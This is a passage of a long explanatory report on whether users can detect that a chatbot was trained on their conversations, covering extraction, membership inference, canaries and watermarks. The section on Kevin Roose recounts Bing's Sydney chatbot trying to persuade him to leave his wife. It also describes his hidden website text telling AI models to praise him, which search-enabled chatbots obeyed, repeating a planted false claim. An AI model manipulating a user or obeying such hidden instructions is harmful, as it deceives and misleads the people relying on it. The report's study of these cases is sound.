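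Similarity of meaning suits the team's question of whether a competitor could recover the value of a company's training data. It is riskier for a user trying to prove a claim, since two people can easily ask for the same thing in different words. The maths example is convincing because the generated explanation repeats the original's typing errors, such as "(12)3" for 12³, which are unlikely to have arisen independently. Several of the wrong answer options do differ from the original.

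The team also tested Open-Reasoner-Zero, a model trained by reinforcement learning, in which the developer supplies questions and rewards correct answers. This training does not directly teach the model to write the questions, but some of the 100,000 outputs contained training questions word for word. During training, the probability of the model producing some questions rose from 10⁻¹¹ to 10⁻⁵.

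This matters for chats, where the user's message takes the place of the question. Zhang, Zhao and colleagues state that user messages cannot be extracted from the systems they studied, because training uses them only as context. The questions that Barbero and colleagues recovered suggest that this does not always hold, although the two teams studied different models and training methods.

Zhang, Zhao and colleagues extracted summaries of users' requests from task bots, which handle jobs such as booking restaurants. These bots keep a running record of what the customer wants, for example Chinese food in the north of town at seven o'clock, and developers train the model to write this record. The attack generates many candidate records and ranks them by how likely they are to be training data. The researchers then checked the top 100 against the real data.

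| What the attacker supplied | Best precision, single details | Best precision, complete records |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing from the record | 67% | 26% |
| Part of the record | 100% | Over 70% |

Precision here means the share of the top candidates that were in the training data. These are the best cases, and the attack needs token probabilities, which a chat window doesn't show. Even a correct record may not come from the individual claimant's conversations, because many customers want Chinese food in the north of town. A phone number would be easier to tie to the claimant, since it usually belongs to one person or household.

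Failure to extract a text doesn't show that it was absent from the training data. Training made the questions whose probability rose to 10⁻⁵ a million times more likely, but a person who sampled 100 outputs with the right prompt would have had only a 1 in 1,000 chance of seeing any given one. In Wei and colleagues' experiments, repeated passages likewise affected a model's probabilities well before it could reproduce them. Extraction is harder for users of closed products, because the company controls the special markers and the attack on OLMo 2 doesn't carry over directly.

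### Kevin Roose and the public web

A conversation can also reach a model by becoming public, and the provider's training settings then no longer control who uses it. The best-known possible example is technology columnist Kevin Roose's February 2023 chat with Microsoft's Bing chatbot, which called itself Sydney, declared its love for Roose and tried to persuade him to leave his wife. The New York Times described the exchange in *A Conversation With Bing’s Chatbot Left Me Deeply Unsettled* and published the full transcript, and many other outlets then covered it.

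For months afterwards, readers sent Roose screenshots of other chatbots that became oddly hostile when his name came up. More than a year after the Sydney story, a user asked a version of Llama 3, an open-weight model from Meta, "How do you feel about Kevin Roose these days?" It answered with a rant several paragraphs long that ended "I hate Kevin Roose", according to Roose's New York Times column *How Do You Change a Chatbot’s Mind?* (2024), as quoted by Longreads. In Roose's view, models had learned to associate his name with the demise of a prominent chatbot and so saw him as a threat.

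The first half of that explanation is plausible. Meta had no part in the Bing chat, so if the chat did affect Llama 3, it very probably did so through published text. The second half, that the model holds a grudge, isn't needed. The web developer Bjarnason argued that the model was merely repeating the most common reaction to Roose's name on the internet. Nobody seems to have checked whether that reaction was hatred, but his explanation fits the evidence.

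The evidence is also weaker than it seems. Readers had much more reason to send in hostile answers than dull ones. Llama 3 was asked about its feelings, and the phrase "these days" implied a history. A fair test would have asked the model a neutral question about Roose a few hundred times, and the same question about 50 other technology columnists. Anyone could have run this test, since Llama 3 is open-weight.

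If the test had shown that the model was unusually hostile to Roose, it would still be unclear which text was responsible. The transcript was one document among a great many articles, jokes and arguments about it. Zhang, Das and colleagues point out, in discussing membership tests, that publishing a text can change other texts that a model trains on, even if the model never trains on the original. Llama 3 could therefore have become hostile to Roose without training on the transcript. In that case, the transcript's influence might be zero if we measure it by removing only the transcript and keeping the commentary. But none of the commentary would exist without the chat, so in a looser sense the chat probably did influence later models. Sydney's general reputation depended less on Roose, since the chatbot had rattled other users before him, as Fortune (2023) reported.

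Roose then put invisible text on his website telling AI models to portray him favourably. Chatbots began to praise him within days, according to The Decoder's *New York Times writer exposes how AI models can be fooled*. He had also planted a false claim that he won a Nobel Peace Prize for building orphanages on the moon, and ChatGPT repeated it, though it labelled the detail as humorous. Companies rarely train and release a new model within days of a web page changing. Harrison Dupré's *Shady Firms Say They’re Already Manipulating Chatbots to Say Nice Things* points to a likelier cause, which is that chatbots with web search take their answers from the pages they find. Some of the earlier hostility could have come from search as well. To check whether a model itself has changed, a user has to turn search off first.

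### Shared links

Roose's chat became public because a newspaper printed it. Many others have become public through the "share" button, which creates a web address for a conversation. *Thousands of private user conversations with Elon Musk's Grok AI chatbot* (Nolan, 2025) reported that search engines had indexed more than 370,000 chats with Grok, xAI's chatbot. Grok had published the links automatically and left them open to search engines, apparently without users' knowledge. Google also indexed over 4,500 ChatGPT conversations whose users had chosen to make them discoverable, and OpenAI withdrew that option.

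In July 2026, at least 200 Claude conversations also appeared in Google's results, according to TechSpot's *Hundreds of shared Claude chats, including resumes and health details*. Horne (2026) reports in *Ever shared a Claude chat?* that Anthropic responded that it gives search engines no directory of shared chats, and that a link becomes discoverable only when someone posts it publicly. The links have since disappeared from the results.

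When shared chats disappear from Google, copies made earlier remain. For *ShareChat* (2025), Yan, Nguyen and colleagues searched the Internet Archive, which keeps old copies of web pages, for the addresses of shared chats. They used software to remove names, phone numbers and similar details, then released 142,808 conversations as a public dataset, including about 103,000 from ChatGPT and 946 from Claude. *The ShareLM Collection and Plugin* (2024) reports that an earlier browser plugin, ShareGPT, collected over 400,000 ChatGPT conversations from people who chose to share them, and that 90,000 of those became a dataset. Any developer can download such datasets, including competitors of the company whose chatbot the user talked to.

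A user can search a public dataset that may have been used for training for their own words. A match shows that the conversation was available to every developer from a certain date, though not that any of them trained on it. A match also weakens the claim that a company ignored a user's opt-out. Suppose the inventor of the heron rule opted out of training but also shared the chat by link. If a later model recited the chat, the company could have collected it from the web, as any other developer could.

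## Statistical tests for membership

A model may be unable to recite any of a conversation it trained on, but an investigator can still look for weaker traces in the probabilities it gives to the conversation's words. This is a form of membership inference, which uses statistical tests of a model's response to a text to guess whether the text was in its training data. Most of these tests need token probabilities. The tests work very well on a few kinds of text, but on ordinary chats they are far too weak to settle a dispute about one conversation.

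### From loss to a likelihood ratio

Most tests start from the same loss that training uses, ℓ(x), which is the average of −log(probability) over the tokens of a text x. If the model gives each token of the heron chat a probability of 5%, the loss is 3.00, and at 5.5% it is 2.90.

A training update on a chat x changes the model's parameters by −η∇ℓ(x), which lowers the chat's loss by about η‖∇ℓ(x)‖² when the step size η is small. An update on another text y lowers the chat's loss by about η∇ℓ(x)·∇ℓ(y). This reduction is large when the two gradients point in similar directions, and negative when they point in opposite directions, which means the loss rises. Training on a near-copy of the chat therefore lowers the chat's loss almost as much as training on the chat itself, and later training on other material can undo part of the reduction.

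The simplest test treats any text whose loss is below a threshold as training data, but it mostly picks out text that is easy to predict. The numbers from 1 to 500 have a low loss in any decent model, while a chat full of rare surnames may have a high loss even after the model has trained on it. The investigator therefore needs to know what the loss would have been if the model had not trained on the text, and researchers have tried several ways to estimate this.

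One way to account for text that is easy to predict is to divide the model's loss by the size of the text after compression with an ordinary program such as zlib. Predictable text compresses well, so a low loss on it no longer stands out. Another way is to compare the loss on the text with the loss on altered copies, for example in lower case or with some words swapped, since a model that trained on the exact wording should have a lower loss on it. The Min-K% test uses only the tokens to which the model gave the lowest probability, often the bottom fifth, because a text should contain fewer very unlikely tokens if the model trained on it. An investigator can also subtract the model's loss from that of a reference model, which is similar but did not train on the text.

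A single reference model may differ from the target for many reasons. The likelihood ratio attack (LiRA) uses many of them, some trained with the text and some without. The investigator records the loss of each one on the text, fits a bell curve to each group, and calculates

Λ(x) = p(ℓ(x) | trained with x) / p(ℓ(x) | trained without x).

Suppose that the heron chat's loss averages 2.90 in models that trained on it and 3.00 in models that did not, with a standard deviation of 0.05 in both groups. If the model under investigation has a loss of 2.92, then Λ = exp((0.08² − 0.02²) / (2 × 0.05²)) ≈ 3.3. The observed loss is therefore 3.3 times as likely if the model trained on the chat as if it did not. This is some evidence of training, but about one in 18 models that never trained on the chat would have a loss this low.

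### Real chats in an open model

The best evidence on chats comes from *OLMO-DETECT* (Shi, Xiang and colleagues, October 2026). It ran 18 membership tests on the OLMo 2 models, whose training data is public, using nine kinds of text from pre-training, post-training and a stage in between.

Finding fair comparison texts was the difficult part. For each kind of text, the team took unused texts from the same source and discarded any that shared 20% or more of their 13-token sequences with the training data. It then picked training texts that matched the unused ones in number, length and vocabulary, and where possible in date and quality. To check the match, it used a simple classifier to try to separate the two groups by their words alone, without access to the model. The classifier's average AUC was 0.50, no better than chance, so a membership test was unlikely to succeed by exploiting differences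 in vocabulary.

Two of the groups came from WildChat, a public collection of real conversations with ChatGPT. OLMo 2's developers had used some of these conversations as example answers and others in preference tuning. The table gives averages over the four model sizes, with school maths problems for comparison.

| Training data | AUC, average test | AUC, best test | Training texts caught at a 5% false positive rate, average test | Same, best test |
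|---|---|---|---|---|
| WildChat, example answers | 0.60 | 0.78 | 15% | 48% |
| WildChat, preference tuning | 0.50 | 0.60 | 7% | 19% |
| School maths problems with solutions | 0.70 | 0.97 | 40% | 88% |
| All nine kinds | 0.58 | 0.68 | 16% | 28% |

The compression test, one of the oldest and simplest, had the best overall AUC, 0.68. A test that learned from labelled examples of training and non-training texts also scored 0.68, but dropped to 0.61 on kinds of text it had not learned from. An outsider investigating ChatGPT would not have such labels.

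Min-K%++, a variant of Min-K% that adjusts for how spread out the model's predictions are at each token, scored 0.78 on example answers. That is well above chance, and it was stable across model sizes. On the preference-tuning chats it scored 0.44, slightly worse than guessing. A user doesn't know how a company used a chat, so they wouldn't know whether to trust Min-K%++. Running all the tests and reporting the most incriminating result would raise the false positive rate well above 5%.

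Preference tuning probably leaves so little trace because it doesn't have to make either of the answers it compares more probable. OLMo 2's developers used DPO, which widens the gap between the probabilities of a preferred and a rejected answer. A conversation used only to train a reward model is even harder to detect.

The maths results show that the tests can work. On the larger models, several tests almost perfectly separated school maths problems used in training from unused ones. The subject doesn't explain this, because maths discussions from web forums were about as hard to detect as other forum posts. Repetition doesn't explain it either, because one group of web pages appeared nine times each in training, on average, and was harder to detect than maths problems that appeared 1.5 times. Chats appear to have much less of whatever makes the school maths problems so easy to detect.

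The chat figures warrant caution because the samples were small. For each model, the team tested about 65 WildChat conversations from the example answers and as many unused ones, so a 5% false positive rate means about three unused conversations wrongly flagged. Samples this small can't show whether any test could reach the far lower rates that an accusation would need. The team also left out tests that use reference models. Its checks on other model families covered maths and web pages, so the chat results come from OLMo 2 alone. The largest model had 32 billion parameters, but detection improved little beyond 13 billion.

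### Why earlier tests looked better

*Strong Membership Inference Attacks on Massive Datasets and (Moderately) Large Language Models* (Hayes, Shumailov and colleagues, 2025) says that earlier papers had reported AUCs of about 0.8. Many of those earlier papers used a model's training cutoff to sort texts into training texts and unused ones. A popular benchmark, for example, treated Wikipedia pages from before 2017 as training texts and pages from after 2023 as unused. The later pages describe later events, so a test can score well by telling old pages from new ones, even if it can't detect whether a page was used in training.

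Shi and colleagues measured how much matching matters by repeating their experiment with training texts that they had not matched to the unused ones. The mismatch changed AUCs by as much as 0.42, raising some and lowering others. On web pages about maths, it raised the AUC of the plain loss test by 0.29 and lowered that of the compression test by 0.31. A poor comparison group can therefore hide real membership or suggest membership where there is none.

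A user could easily make the same mistake by comparing chats from 2024, which a model might have trained on, with chats from last week, which it can't have. The recent chats mention newer products and events, and they contain replies by a newer chatbot, whose style may be harder for the older model to predict. The older chats would then have a lower loss even if the company had never trained the model on any of them.

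### What 128 reference models can achieve

Most of these tests take little compute, so one that uses more might succeed. Hayes and colleagues trained over 4,000 GPT-2-style models, with 10 million to 1 billion parameters, and used LiRA with 128 reference models. They trained each one on a random half of the same collection of web pages, so every page was in the training data of about half the models. The team knew the target model's design, its training recipe and the collection its data came from, and few investigators would ever know all three.

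When the team matched the amount of data to the model's size and used each text once, as is common in large pre-training runs, the highest AUC was 0.699, and the largest model's was 0.553. The test could work better under other conditions. For a 140-million-parameter model, the AUC was 0.753 after one pass through only about a million texts, and 0.797 after ten passes through about seven million.

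The team also examined the 1,000 texts that LiRA most strongly identified as training data, out of a pool of about 14 million. The model had trained on 713 of them. That success rate depended on half the pool being training data. If only 1% had been, the same threshold would have been right about 2% of the time. The model hardly ever reproduced the 713 texts that LiRA had correctly identified. The easiest one to extract would have taken about 230,000 attempts for a 90% chance of success.

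Chance in the training process also affects the verdicts. Hayes and colleagues found that retraining the same kind of model with a different random seed, which changes the order of the data, could flip the verdict for many texts. Longer texts and those from late in training were easier to detect, so a long chat used in post-training may be easier to detect than these averages suggest. But nobody outside the company could train 128 models on the scale of ChatGPT's, and a company would be very unlikely to do so to answer one user.

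### Near-copies

All these tests check for one exact text, but training data contains many texts that resemble each other. Liu, Liu and colleagues showed in *Near-Duplicate Families Break Exact-Record Membership Inference* (September 2026) that this can make the results badly misleading. They found 200 news articles that other sites had republished with changes, and trained copies of a 2.8-billion-parameter model with or without each article and its near-copies.

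With no near-copies in the data, LiRA recognised the articles almost perfectly, and its threshold was set for a 1% false positive rate under those conditions. When applied to models that had trained on near-copies of an article but not on the article itself, the test wrongly identified 99.7% of the articles as training data. For articles without near-copies, the false positive rate stayed close to 1%. After the closest copies were removed and the models retrained, the looser copies that remained still caused false positives in over 90% of cases.

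The overall false positive rate depends on how common near-copies are. If π is the share of unused texts with a near-copy in the training data, the rate is

(1 − π) × P(positive | no near-copy) + π × P(positive | near-copy).

With π at 10% and the figures above, this gives 0.9 × 1% + 0.1 × 99.7% ≈ 10.9%, more than ten times the advertised rate.

How serious this is for a chat depends on where its near-copies come from. The company's de-identified version of the heron chat is a near-copy of what the user remembers typing, and a test that detects it has found what the user was looking for. But near-copies may also exist because the user posted the rule on a chess forum, shared the chat by a link that ended up in a public dataset, or used a prompt that thousands of people copy from the same website. The test responds to all of these in the same way. Liu and colleagues recommend that an investigator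 who can't rule out near-copies report only that the model trained on this text or something very like it.

An investigator who knows that the training data contained the near-copies can test for the exact passage more accurately. In a second experiment, with Wikipedia articles, the team set the threshold using models that had all trained on the near-copies, and could again tell almost perfectly whether a model had also trained on the exact passage. For a commercial chatbot, only the company could know whether the training data contained near-copies.

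### Many chats from one person

A user with 5,000 chats has an advantage over a user with one, because small signals add up. Kandpal, Pillutla and colleagues (2023), in *User Inference Attacks on Large Language Models*, proposed a test of whether a model trained on a particular person's data. The investigator collects m texts by that person and averages the comparison with a reference model:

T = (1/m) × Σ [log p(xᵢ) − log p_ref(xᵢ)].

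A high average suggests that the model predicts this person's writing better than it would if it had not trained on their data. The test can use texts that the company did not train on, since people repeat their vocabulary, topics and turns of phrase. Chatbot users might therefore be able to use old emails if they have deleted their chats or if the chats may have been de-identified. The test does need a reference model that resembles the target but has not trained on the person's data.

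By a rough calculation, averaging scores over 100 chats could raise a test's AUC from 0.60, the average for WildChat example answers, to 0.99. This assumes that the chats are independent and that scores for members and non-members follow bell curves of equal width. The AUC is then Φ(d/√2), where Φ is the cumulative normal distribution and d is the gap between the two groups' averages in standard deviations. An AUC of 0.60 corresponds to a gap of 0.36. Averaging over m chats multiplies the gap by √m, so 100 chats increase it to 3.6.

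This assumes that the company trained on all 100 chats. If it trained on only a fraction f of the user's chats, the gap shrinks to 0.36 × f × √m, and the number of chats needed grows with 1/f². If it used one chat in 20, the user would need 40,000 chats to restore the original gap, or 11 years' worth at ten a day. If it used one in 1,000, the user would need 100 million. Pooling is therefore nearly useless when the company trained on only a small share of the user's chats. The odds could be somewhat better if the chats are similar in style, because training on one would then also lower the loss on others.

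Pooling also reduces only random error. Suppose the reference model is worse at this user's dialect by 0.05 standard deviations per chat, for reasons unrelated to training on the user's data. Over 10,000 chats, this bias shifts the pooled score by five standard deviations, which looks like overwhelming proof that the model was trained on the user's chats. A user's public blog can cause a similar error, because the model may have learned their style from it.

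Dataset inference, which Maini and colleagues developed for language models in *LLM Dataset Inference* (2024), replaces the reference model with a second set of texts. The investigator takes the texts that the company may have used and a comparable set that it certainly didn't use, and calculates many membership scores for each text. The investigator uses part of the data to learn which scores separate the two sets and combines them into a single score. The rest of the data is used to test whether the sets' average combined scores differ by more than chance would explain. The test works only if the two sets are comparable. Maini and colleagues suggested that an author could use unpublished drafts as the second set.

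### Whether such a test can be a proof

Zhang, Das and colleagues argue that no membership test on ordinary data can prove that a company trained on it. To convince a third party, a claimant has to show that the test has a low false positive rate, which they define as

FPR = Pr[T(f, x) ∈ S], where f ∼ Train(D without x).

A membership test is positive when the model's score on a text falls within a certain range. To measure the test's false positive rate, someone would have to train the same model many times without the text and count how often the result was still positive. A claimant can't do that, so the company can always reply that the score would have been the same without the text.

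The argument's premise that a claimant needs to know the test's error rate is hard to dispute. A court may well combine a weak test with other evidence, but it still has to know how weak the test is. Using a likelihood ratio doesn't remove this need, because its denominator, like the false positive rate, depends on the test's results for models trained without the text.

The error rate has to describe the text in question, x, in retrained models, because the rate on other texts in the deployed model can be very different. Zhang and colleagues illustrate this with an invented model that, without training on x, has a loss on x of either 0 or 1 with equal probability, and a loss of 1 on every other unused text. A test that flags low loss has a false positive rate of zero on the other texts but 50% on x. The example is extreme, but verdicts flipped between training runs in Hayes and colleagues'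 experiments, which shows that luck of this kind is real. If the claimant had picked x at random from a group of similar texts, the average error over the group would be a fair measure, and Zhang and colleagues accept a test built that way. But users normally pick the chat that the model's answers reminded them of.

Outsiders can't retrain the model because they lack the data, the recipe and the money. The company could if it were willing to pay for it, and if the chat was used only in post-training, it would need to rerun only that stage. This doesn't help the claimant unless the company cooperates, and the company could also respond with a training log, possibly forged, that omits the chat.

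The last premise is that every substitute for retraining fails. Texts from after the training cutoff differ from earlier ones, as the inflated benchmarks showed. Texts from just before and just after the cutoff are more alike, but the company may have collected texts from that source long before the cutoff, in which case neither group was in the training data. The official cutoff can also be unreliable. Zhang and colleagues note that OpenAI acknowledges its training data may include later material, including in post-training, where a user's chats are most likely to matter.

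Comparing a published article with its unpublished drafts has drawn two objections. One is that the finished article differs in quality from its drafts, and the other is that publication affects what other people write. To illustrate the second, suppose J. K. Rowling had picked Harry Potter's name at random and could equally have called him Leo Osborne. A model that never trained on the books would still assign a higher probability to "Harry Potter", because it trained on reviews, fan pages and news about him.

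This objection is strong for books but much weaker for private chats, because other people don't write reviews or fan fiction about them. If the inventor of the heron rule told no one else about it, the rest of the training data would be the same whether or not the chat had taken place. A chat user might also be able to create a fair comparison set, which is the best case for dataset inference. The user could turn memory off, write each opening message, and only then flip a coin to decide whether to send it in an ordinary chat or a temporary one, which OpenAI keeps out of training. When a new model is released, the user would compare its losses on the two groups of messages.

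If the two modes otherwise work alike, only the coin flip separates the groups, so the user can calculate the false positive rate without retraining any model. They would reshuffle the labels thousands of times and count how often a gap as large as the real one appears. If the company had secretly trained on the temporary chats as well, the test might miss the training, but it would not lead to a false accusation. The coin flip meets Zhang and colleagues' condition that the choice of text be random and unrelated to the rest of the training data. They propose meeting this condition with planted random strings.

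The method can require many chats. If the signal is as strong as the one found in WildChat example answers and the company trained on every ordinary chat, about 200 chats in each group would give a gap of 3.6 standard errors. If the company trained on one in 20, the user would need about 80,000 in each group for the same gap. The user would also need token probabilities from the new model. The method doesn't work for existing chats, because people choose temporary mode for reasons such as an embarrassing question, so the two groups will differ in subject. Zhang and colleagues are therefore right about the case most users care about, an ordinary chat that the user singled out afterwards.

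### What a positive or negative result is worth

Suppose that a given chat has a 1% chance of having entered training, and that a test catches 8% of training chats at a 5% false positive rate. This is about as good as the average test was on WildChat conversations from preference tuning. After a positive result, the probability that the model trained on the chat is

(0.01 × 0.08) / (0.01 × 0.08 + 0.99 × 0.05) = 0.0008 / 0.0503 ≈ 1.6%.

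The user's estimate started at 1% and has hardly changed. The table shows that better tests help less than one might expect when the starting estimate and false positive rate stay the same.

| Share of training chats that the test catches | Probability after a positive result | Probability after a negative result |
|---|---|---|
| 8% | 1.6% | 0.97% |
| 15% (average test, WildChat example answers) | 2.9% | 0.90% |
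| 48% (best test, same chats) | 8.8% | 0.55% |
| 100% | 17% | 0% |

Even if the test caught every training chat, the probability would be only 17%, so the false positive rate has to fall. A test that catches 48% of training chats would need a false positive rate of about 1 in 4,000 to bring the probability to 95%. Confirming a rate that low would take many thousands of well-matched chats that were not used in training. A user with other evidence, such as a reproduced phrase, would start from a higher probability and could reach 95% with a less accurate test.

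A negative result from the 8% test lowers the probability only from 1% to 0.97%, because the test misses 92% of the chats it is meant to find. Such a result gives almost no support to a company's claim that it did not train on a chat.

Even a much better test can miss a chat that the company rewrote before training. In *On the Evidentiary Limits of Membership Inference for Copyright Auditing*, Ertan, Böge and colleagues (2026) found that the leading tests got worse when a model trained on paraphrases that kept the texts' meaning. They concluded that such tests are not enough on their own to show what a model trained on. A company may reword chats without trying to hide anything, because turning them into synthetic training examples also changes their wording.

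Negative results are more informative about heavy use. Suppose a user claims that the company trained the model on hundreds of close copies of the heron chat. If that were true, the model's loss on the chat should be clearly lower than its loss on similar invented rules. An investigator who has token probabilities and finds no difference has good evidence against the claim, but can't rule out that the company trained on the chat once or on thorough paraphrases of it.

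## Planting marks in conversations

Nobody outside the company knows how the model would have scored a user's chat if it had not trained on it. A user can get around this for future chats by planting a random mark in them. Suppose the inventor of the heron rule draws a nine-digit number at random and types it into the chat. A model that did not train on the chat is no more likely to give that number a high score than any of the billion others the user could have drawn. The scores of the unused numbers therefore show how such a model would score the mark, without any retraining.

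Researchers call such a planted string a canary. Carlini and colleagues introduced the method in *The Secret Sharer* (2018) to measure how readily neural networks memorise secrets, such as a made-up credit card number.

### The rank test

The user lists N possible marks, draws one at random and plants only that one. When a new model comes out, the user scores all N marks, for example by the loss the model gives each one, and sorts them. The test is positive if the planted mark is among the top k. Its false positive rate then has a simple bound:

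FPR ≤ k/N.

Zhang and colleagues prove that, for any model trained without the mark, the chance that the mark is in the model's top k of N candidates is at most k/N. This is because at most k candidates can be in the top k, and the user drew the mark from the N candidates at random and independently of the model.

With 1,000 candidates and k = 1, the false positive rate is at most 0.1%. The model may well assign an unusually high probability to one of the strings without having trained on it, but this causes a false positive only if the user happened to draw that string.

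The bound assumes that the user drew the mark at random from a list fixed beforehand, and chose k, the score and the model before seeing any results. It also assumes that the draw affected nothing else in the training data. If the user posts the number on a chess forum, for example, the model may learn it there.

A sceptic will also want proof that the user didn't choose the mark after seeing the results. Before the test, the user can publish a commitment, which is a short cryptographic fingerprint that fixes the list and the draw without revealing them. But a dishonest user could publish 1,000 commitments and later reveal only the lucky one. *Data Provenance Auditing of Fine-Tuned Large Language Models with a Text-Preserving Technique* (Li, Eichler and colleagues, 2025) addresses this by having a trusted third party issue the lists and record the commitments.

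### Using only a chat window

A user who can't see token probabilities can ask the model multiple-choice questions. In *DE-COP*, Duarte, Zhao and colleagues (2024) asked models to pick a book's exact wording from a set that also contained paraphrases. They identified suspect books with an average accuracy of 72% on models that return only text. But a model might prefer the original because it is better written. Choosing marks at random removes this problem, since any of the alternatives could have been planted instead.

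*Robust Data Watermarking in Language Models by Injecting Fictitious Knowledge* (Cui, Wei and colleagues, 2025) used invented facts as marks, such as that a dish called Heritage Pie comes from Argentina and contains pheasant. The heron user could do the same by rolling a ten-sided die three times to choose the town where a club first used the rule, the surname of the club's founder and the prize at its first tournament, and then mentioning all three in the chat.

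When a new model comes out, the user turns off memory and web search and asks about each fact in a new chat, listing the ten alternatives in random order because some models tend to pick the first option. If the model did not train on the original chat, the chance that it picks all three planted answers is 1/10 × 1/10 × 1/10, or 1 in 1,000. This holds even if the model always picks Vienna over Leeds, because the die was equally likely to land on either. If the user accepts two correct answers out of three as a match, the false positive rate rises to 2.8%.

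Testing more models also raises the chance of a false alarm. For a user who tries 20 models and reports any success, that chance is up to 2%, since 20 × 1/1,000 = 1/50. Using five marks instead of three would lower it to at most 1 in 5,000.

### How often a model has to see a mark

The rank test limits false accusations, but it can only detect a mark the model has learned. In most experiments, learning the mark took many copies of it.

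Mapmakers used to draw fictitious streets to catch copyists. In *Copyright Traps for Large Language Models*, Meeus, Shilov and colleagues (2024) applied this idea to books by inserting unusual sentences into them before they were used to train a model on 3 trillion tokens. In *Proving membership in LLM pretraining data via data watermarks*, Wei, Wang and Jia (2024) used marks that already existed. The training data of BLOOM, a 176-billion-parameter model, contained many hashes, nearly random strings that programmers use to identify files. They compared BLOOM's loss on these hashes with its loss on new random strings.

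Li and colleagues hid invisible characters between the words of a document. They later gave the model the first part of the hidden sequence and checked whether it produced the rest, so they needed only its text output.

| Mark | Model size (parameters) | Copies in training | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Trap of 100 tokens, Meeus and colleagues | 1.3 billion | 1 per book | AUC 0.55 |
| Same | 1.3 billion | 100 per book | AUC 0.64 |
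| Same | 1.3 billion | 1,000 per book | AUC 0.75 |
| Hashes, Wei, Wang and Jia | 176 billion | About 90 | Reliable detection at a 5% false positive rate |
| Invented facts, Cui and colleagues | 160 million | 256 documents | Significant at the 5% level |
| Invisible characters, Li and colleagues | 7 billion | 40 or 60 of 1,000 documents | 96.7% of planted marks found, no unused ones |

The trap results are even less encouraging than they look, because the model was trained on the marked books twice. With 25-token traps, even 1,000 copies gave an AUC of only 0.56.

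Longer marks are easier to detect because the loss is averaged over more tokens, so it varies less by chance. Some of the longest hashes, with 128 characters, were very easy to detect after 12 occurrences, while hashes of 32 characters needed more than 100. Larger models also learn marks more easily. When Wei, Wang and Jia increased the amount of training data, the mark weakened in a model with 70 million parameters but hardly at all in one with 410 million. Today's chatbots are far larger than most of the models in the table, but they also train on far more text, so it is hard to say how many copies of a mark a user would need to plant.

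Li and colleagues got by far the clearest results, with no false detections in over 100,000 prompts. But they studied fine-tuning a finished model on a small dataset, and do not claim their method works for pre-training or training on human feedback. A company could also remove the invisible characters with a simple cleaning step, although ChatGPT's interface let them through.

### Watermarked text

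A text watermark spreads the mark over a whole text. At each position, the program that writes the text uses a secret key to make a new division of the vocabulary into "green" and "red" tokens, and it favours the green ones. A model trained on enough of this text becomes slightly more likely to produce green tokens.

To test for this, an investigator runs the suspect model over the watermarked text, records which token it considers most likely at each position, and counts the green ones. If half the vocabulary is green at each position and G of n predictions are green, the test statistic is

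z = (G − n/2) / √(n/4).

With 5,200 green tokens in 10,000 predictions, z is 4, which would happen by chance about once in 30,000 tests. That rate assumes the predictions are independent, so the test in *TextSeal* (2026) scores each short context only once, however often it recurs.

*How Good is Post-Hoc Watermarking With Language Model Rephrasing?* (2025) describes another way a test can wrongly flag a model that was not trained on the text. A model that resembles the one that wrote the text will tend to predict the same words, and the watermarking favoured wordings in which those words were green. The model can therefore appear to have learned the watermark. A safer method is to rewrite the text with many different keys, publish one version at random and keep the others for comparison. The rank test's bound then applies because the published version was chosen at random.

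Watermarks can be detected even when the marked text is a very small share of the training data. In *Perturb Your Data*, Shetty, Haque and colleagues (2025) marked collections of 500 passages by replacing each passage with a chosen paraphrase. After training a model on 5 billion tokens, they detected every collection, though each made up less than 0.001% of the tokens. Their test needs token probabilities and a second model to stand in for the suspect model as it was before training. The p-values are extremely small, but their validity depends on how good that stand-in is, so they lack the guarantee that a random draw provides.

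*Leave No TRACE* (2025) can detect that a model was fine-tuned on the marked dataset using only text the model generates. It looks for the watermark only in words that were hard to predict, where the signal is strongest. All these methods suit publishers better than chatbot users, who would have to run their own messages through watermarking software and send a lot of them. The chatbot's replies may carry the company's own watermark, but traces of it in a later model would not show whose chats that model was trained on.

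### Why a mark in a chat can disappear

These experiments mostly left out several steps that a chat has to pass through before training. De-identification may delete the mark, since OpenAI's Privacy Filter sometimes mistakes random strings for passwords. Filters that remove duplicates may also delete it. In Cui and colleagues' tests, a standard filter removed about half of 25 identical passages, and a more aggressive one also caught repeated random strings. Invented facts, worded differently each time, got past both filters, so they are the better choice for a chat, even though the varied wording made them slightly harder for the models to learn.

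The company may also never select the conversation for training. If it selects one chat in 1,000, a user who needs 90 copies in the training data has to plant the mark in about 90,000 chats.

Even if a chat is selected for training, the developer may not train the model on the user's words, because developers often train only on the chatbot's replies. The user can therefore ask the chatbot to repeat the three facts in its reply. This won't help if a reviewer replaces the reply, or if the developer uses the chat only for preference tuning.

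*Behavioral Canaries* (Chen, Yuan and Kairouz, 2026) proposes planting a behavior instead of a string. An auditor opens accounts on a chat service and uploads documents, some of which contain a random marker. The auditor tells the chatbot to add an odd signature to its answer whenever the marker appears, and gives higher ratings to answers that do so. If the company trains on the documents together with the ratings, the model should later be slightly more likely to produce the signature when the marker appears.

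The Google team simulated this with 100 small models, half of them trained on the documents. With marks in 1% of the tuning data, the test identified 67% of the models that had used the documents, at a false positive rate of 10% (AUC 0.76). Random strings planted in the documents did no better than chance (AUC 0.54). The reward model learned the habit well, but the final model picked up only about a fifth of its preference. With marks in only 0.1% of the data, the signal disappeared.

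Marking 1% of a tuning set takes 310 conversations if the set has 31,000, which a determined auditor could supply, but 10,000 if it has a million. These are the marked conversations that must remain after the company filters its data, a step the team did not simulate. The method also needs token probabilities, and an outsider can't train 50 copies of ChatGPT without the marked conversations to measure the false positive rate. Choosing the marker and signature at random and comparing them with unused ones would remove the need to train those copies.

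*Radioactive Feedback* (2026) shows that scores alone can carry a mark. A model trained on a marked evaluator's scores picked up detectable habits in how it solved problems and laid out its answers, although it was never trained on answers the evaluator wrote. One user's thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings would make up a far smaller part of the training signal than the evaluator's scores did.

If the company turns the chat into synthetic data, traces of it may survive. *Advancing the State-of-the-Art in Empirical Privacy Auditing* (2026) detects canaries in synthetic data by training another model on it and checking whether that model gives the canary a higher probability. But this test requires the synthetic data, which a user doesn't have.

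A mark must get past every one of these obstacles, so the chances multiply. Suppose the company selects one chat in 20, the filters leave the marks intact half the time, half of those chats are used in a form that trains the model on the marks, and one in ten of these leaves enough of a trace for the model to pick all three facts. The test then detects 0.05 × 0.5 × 0.5 × 0.1 = 0.125% of marked chats, or one in 800. Failing to detect a mark is therefore very weak evidence that the chat did not shape the model.

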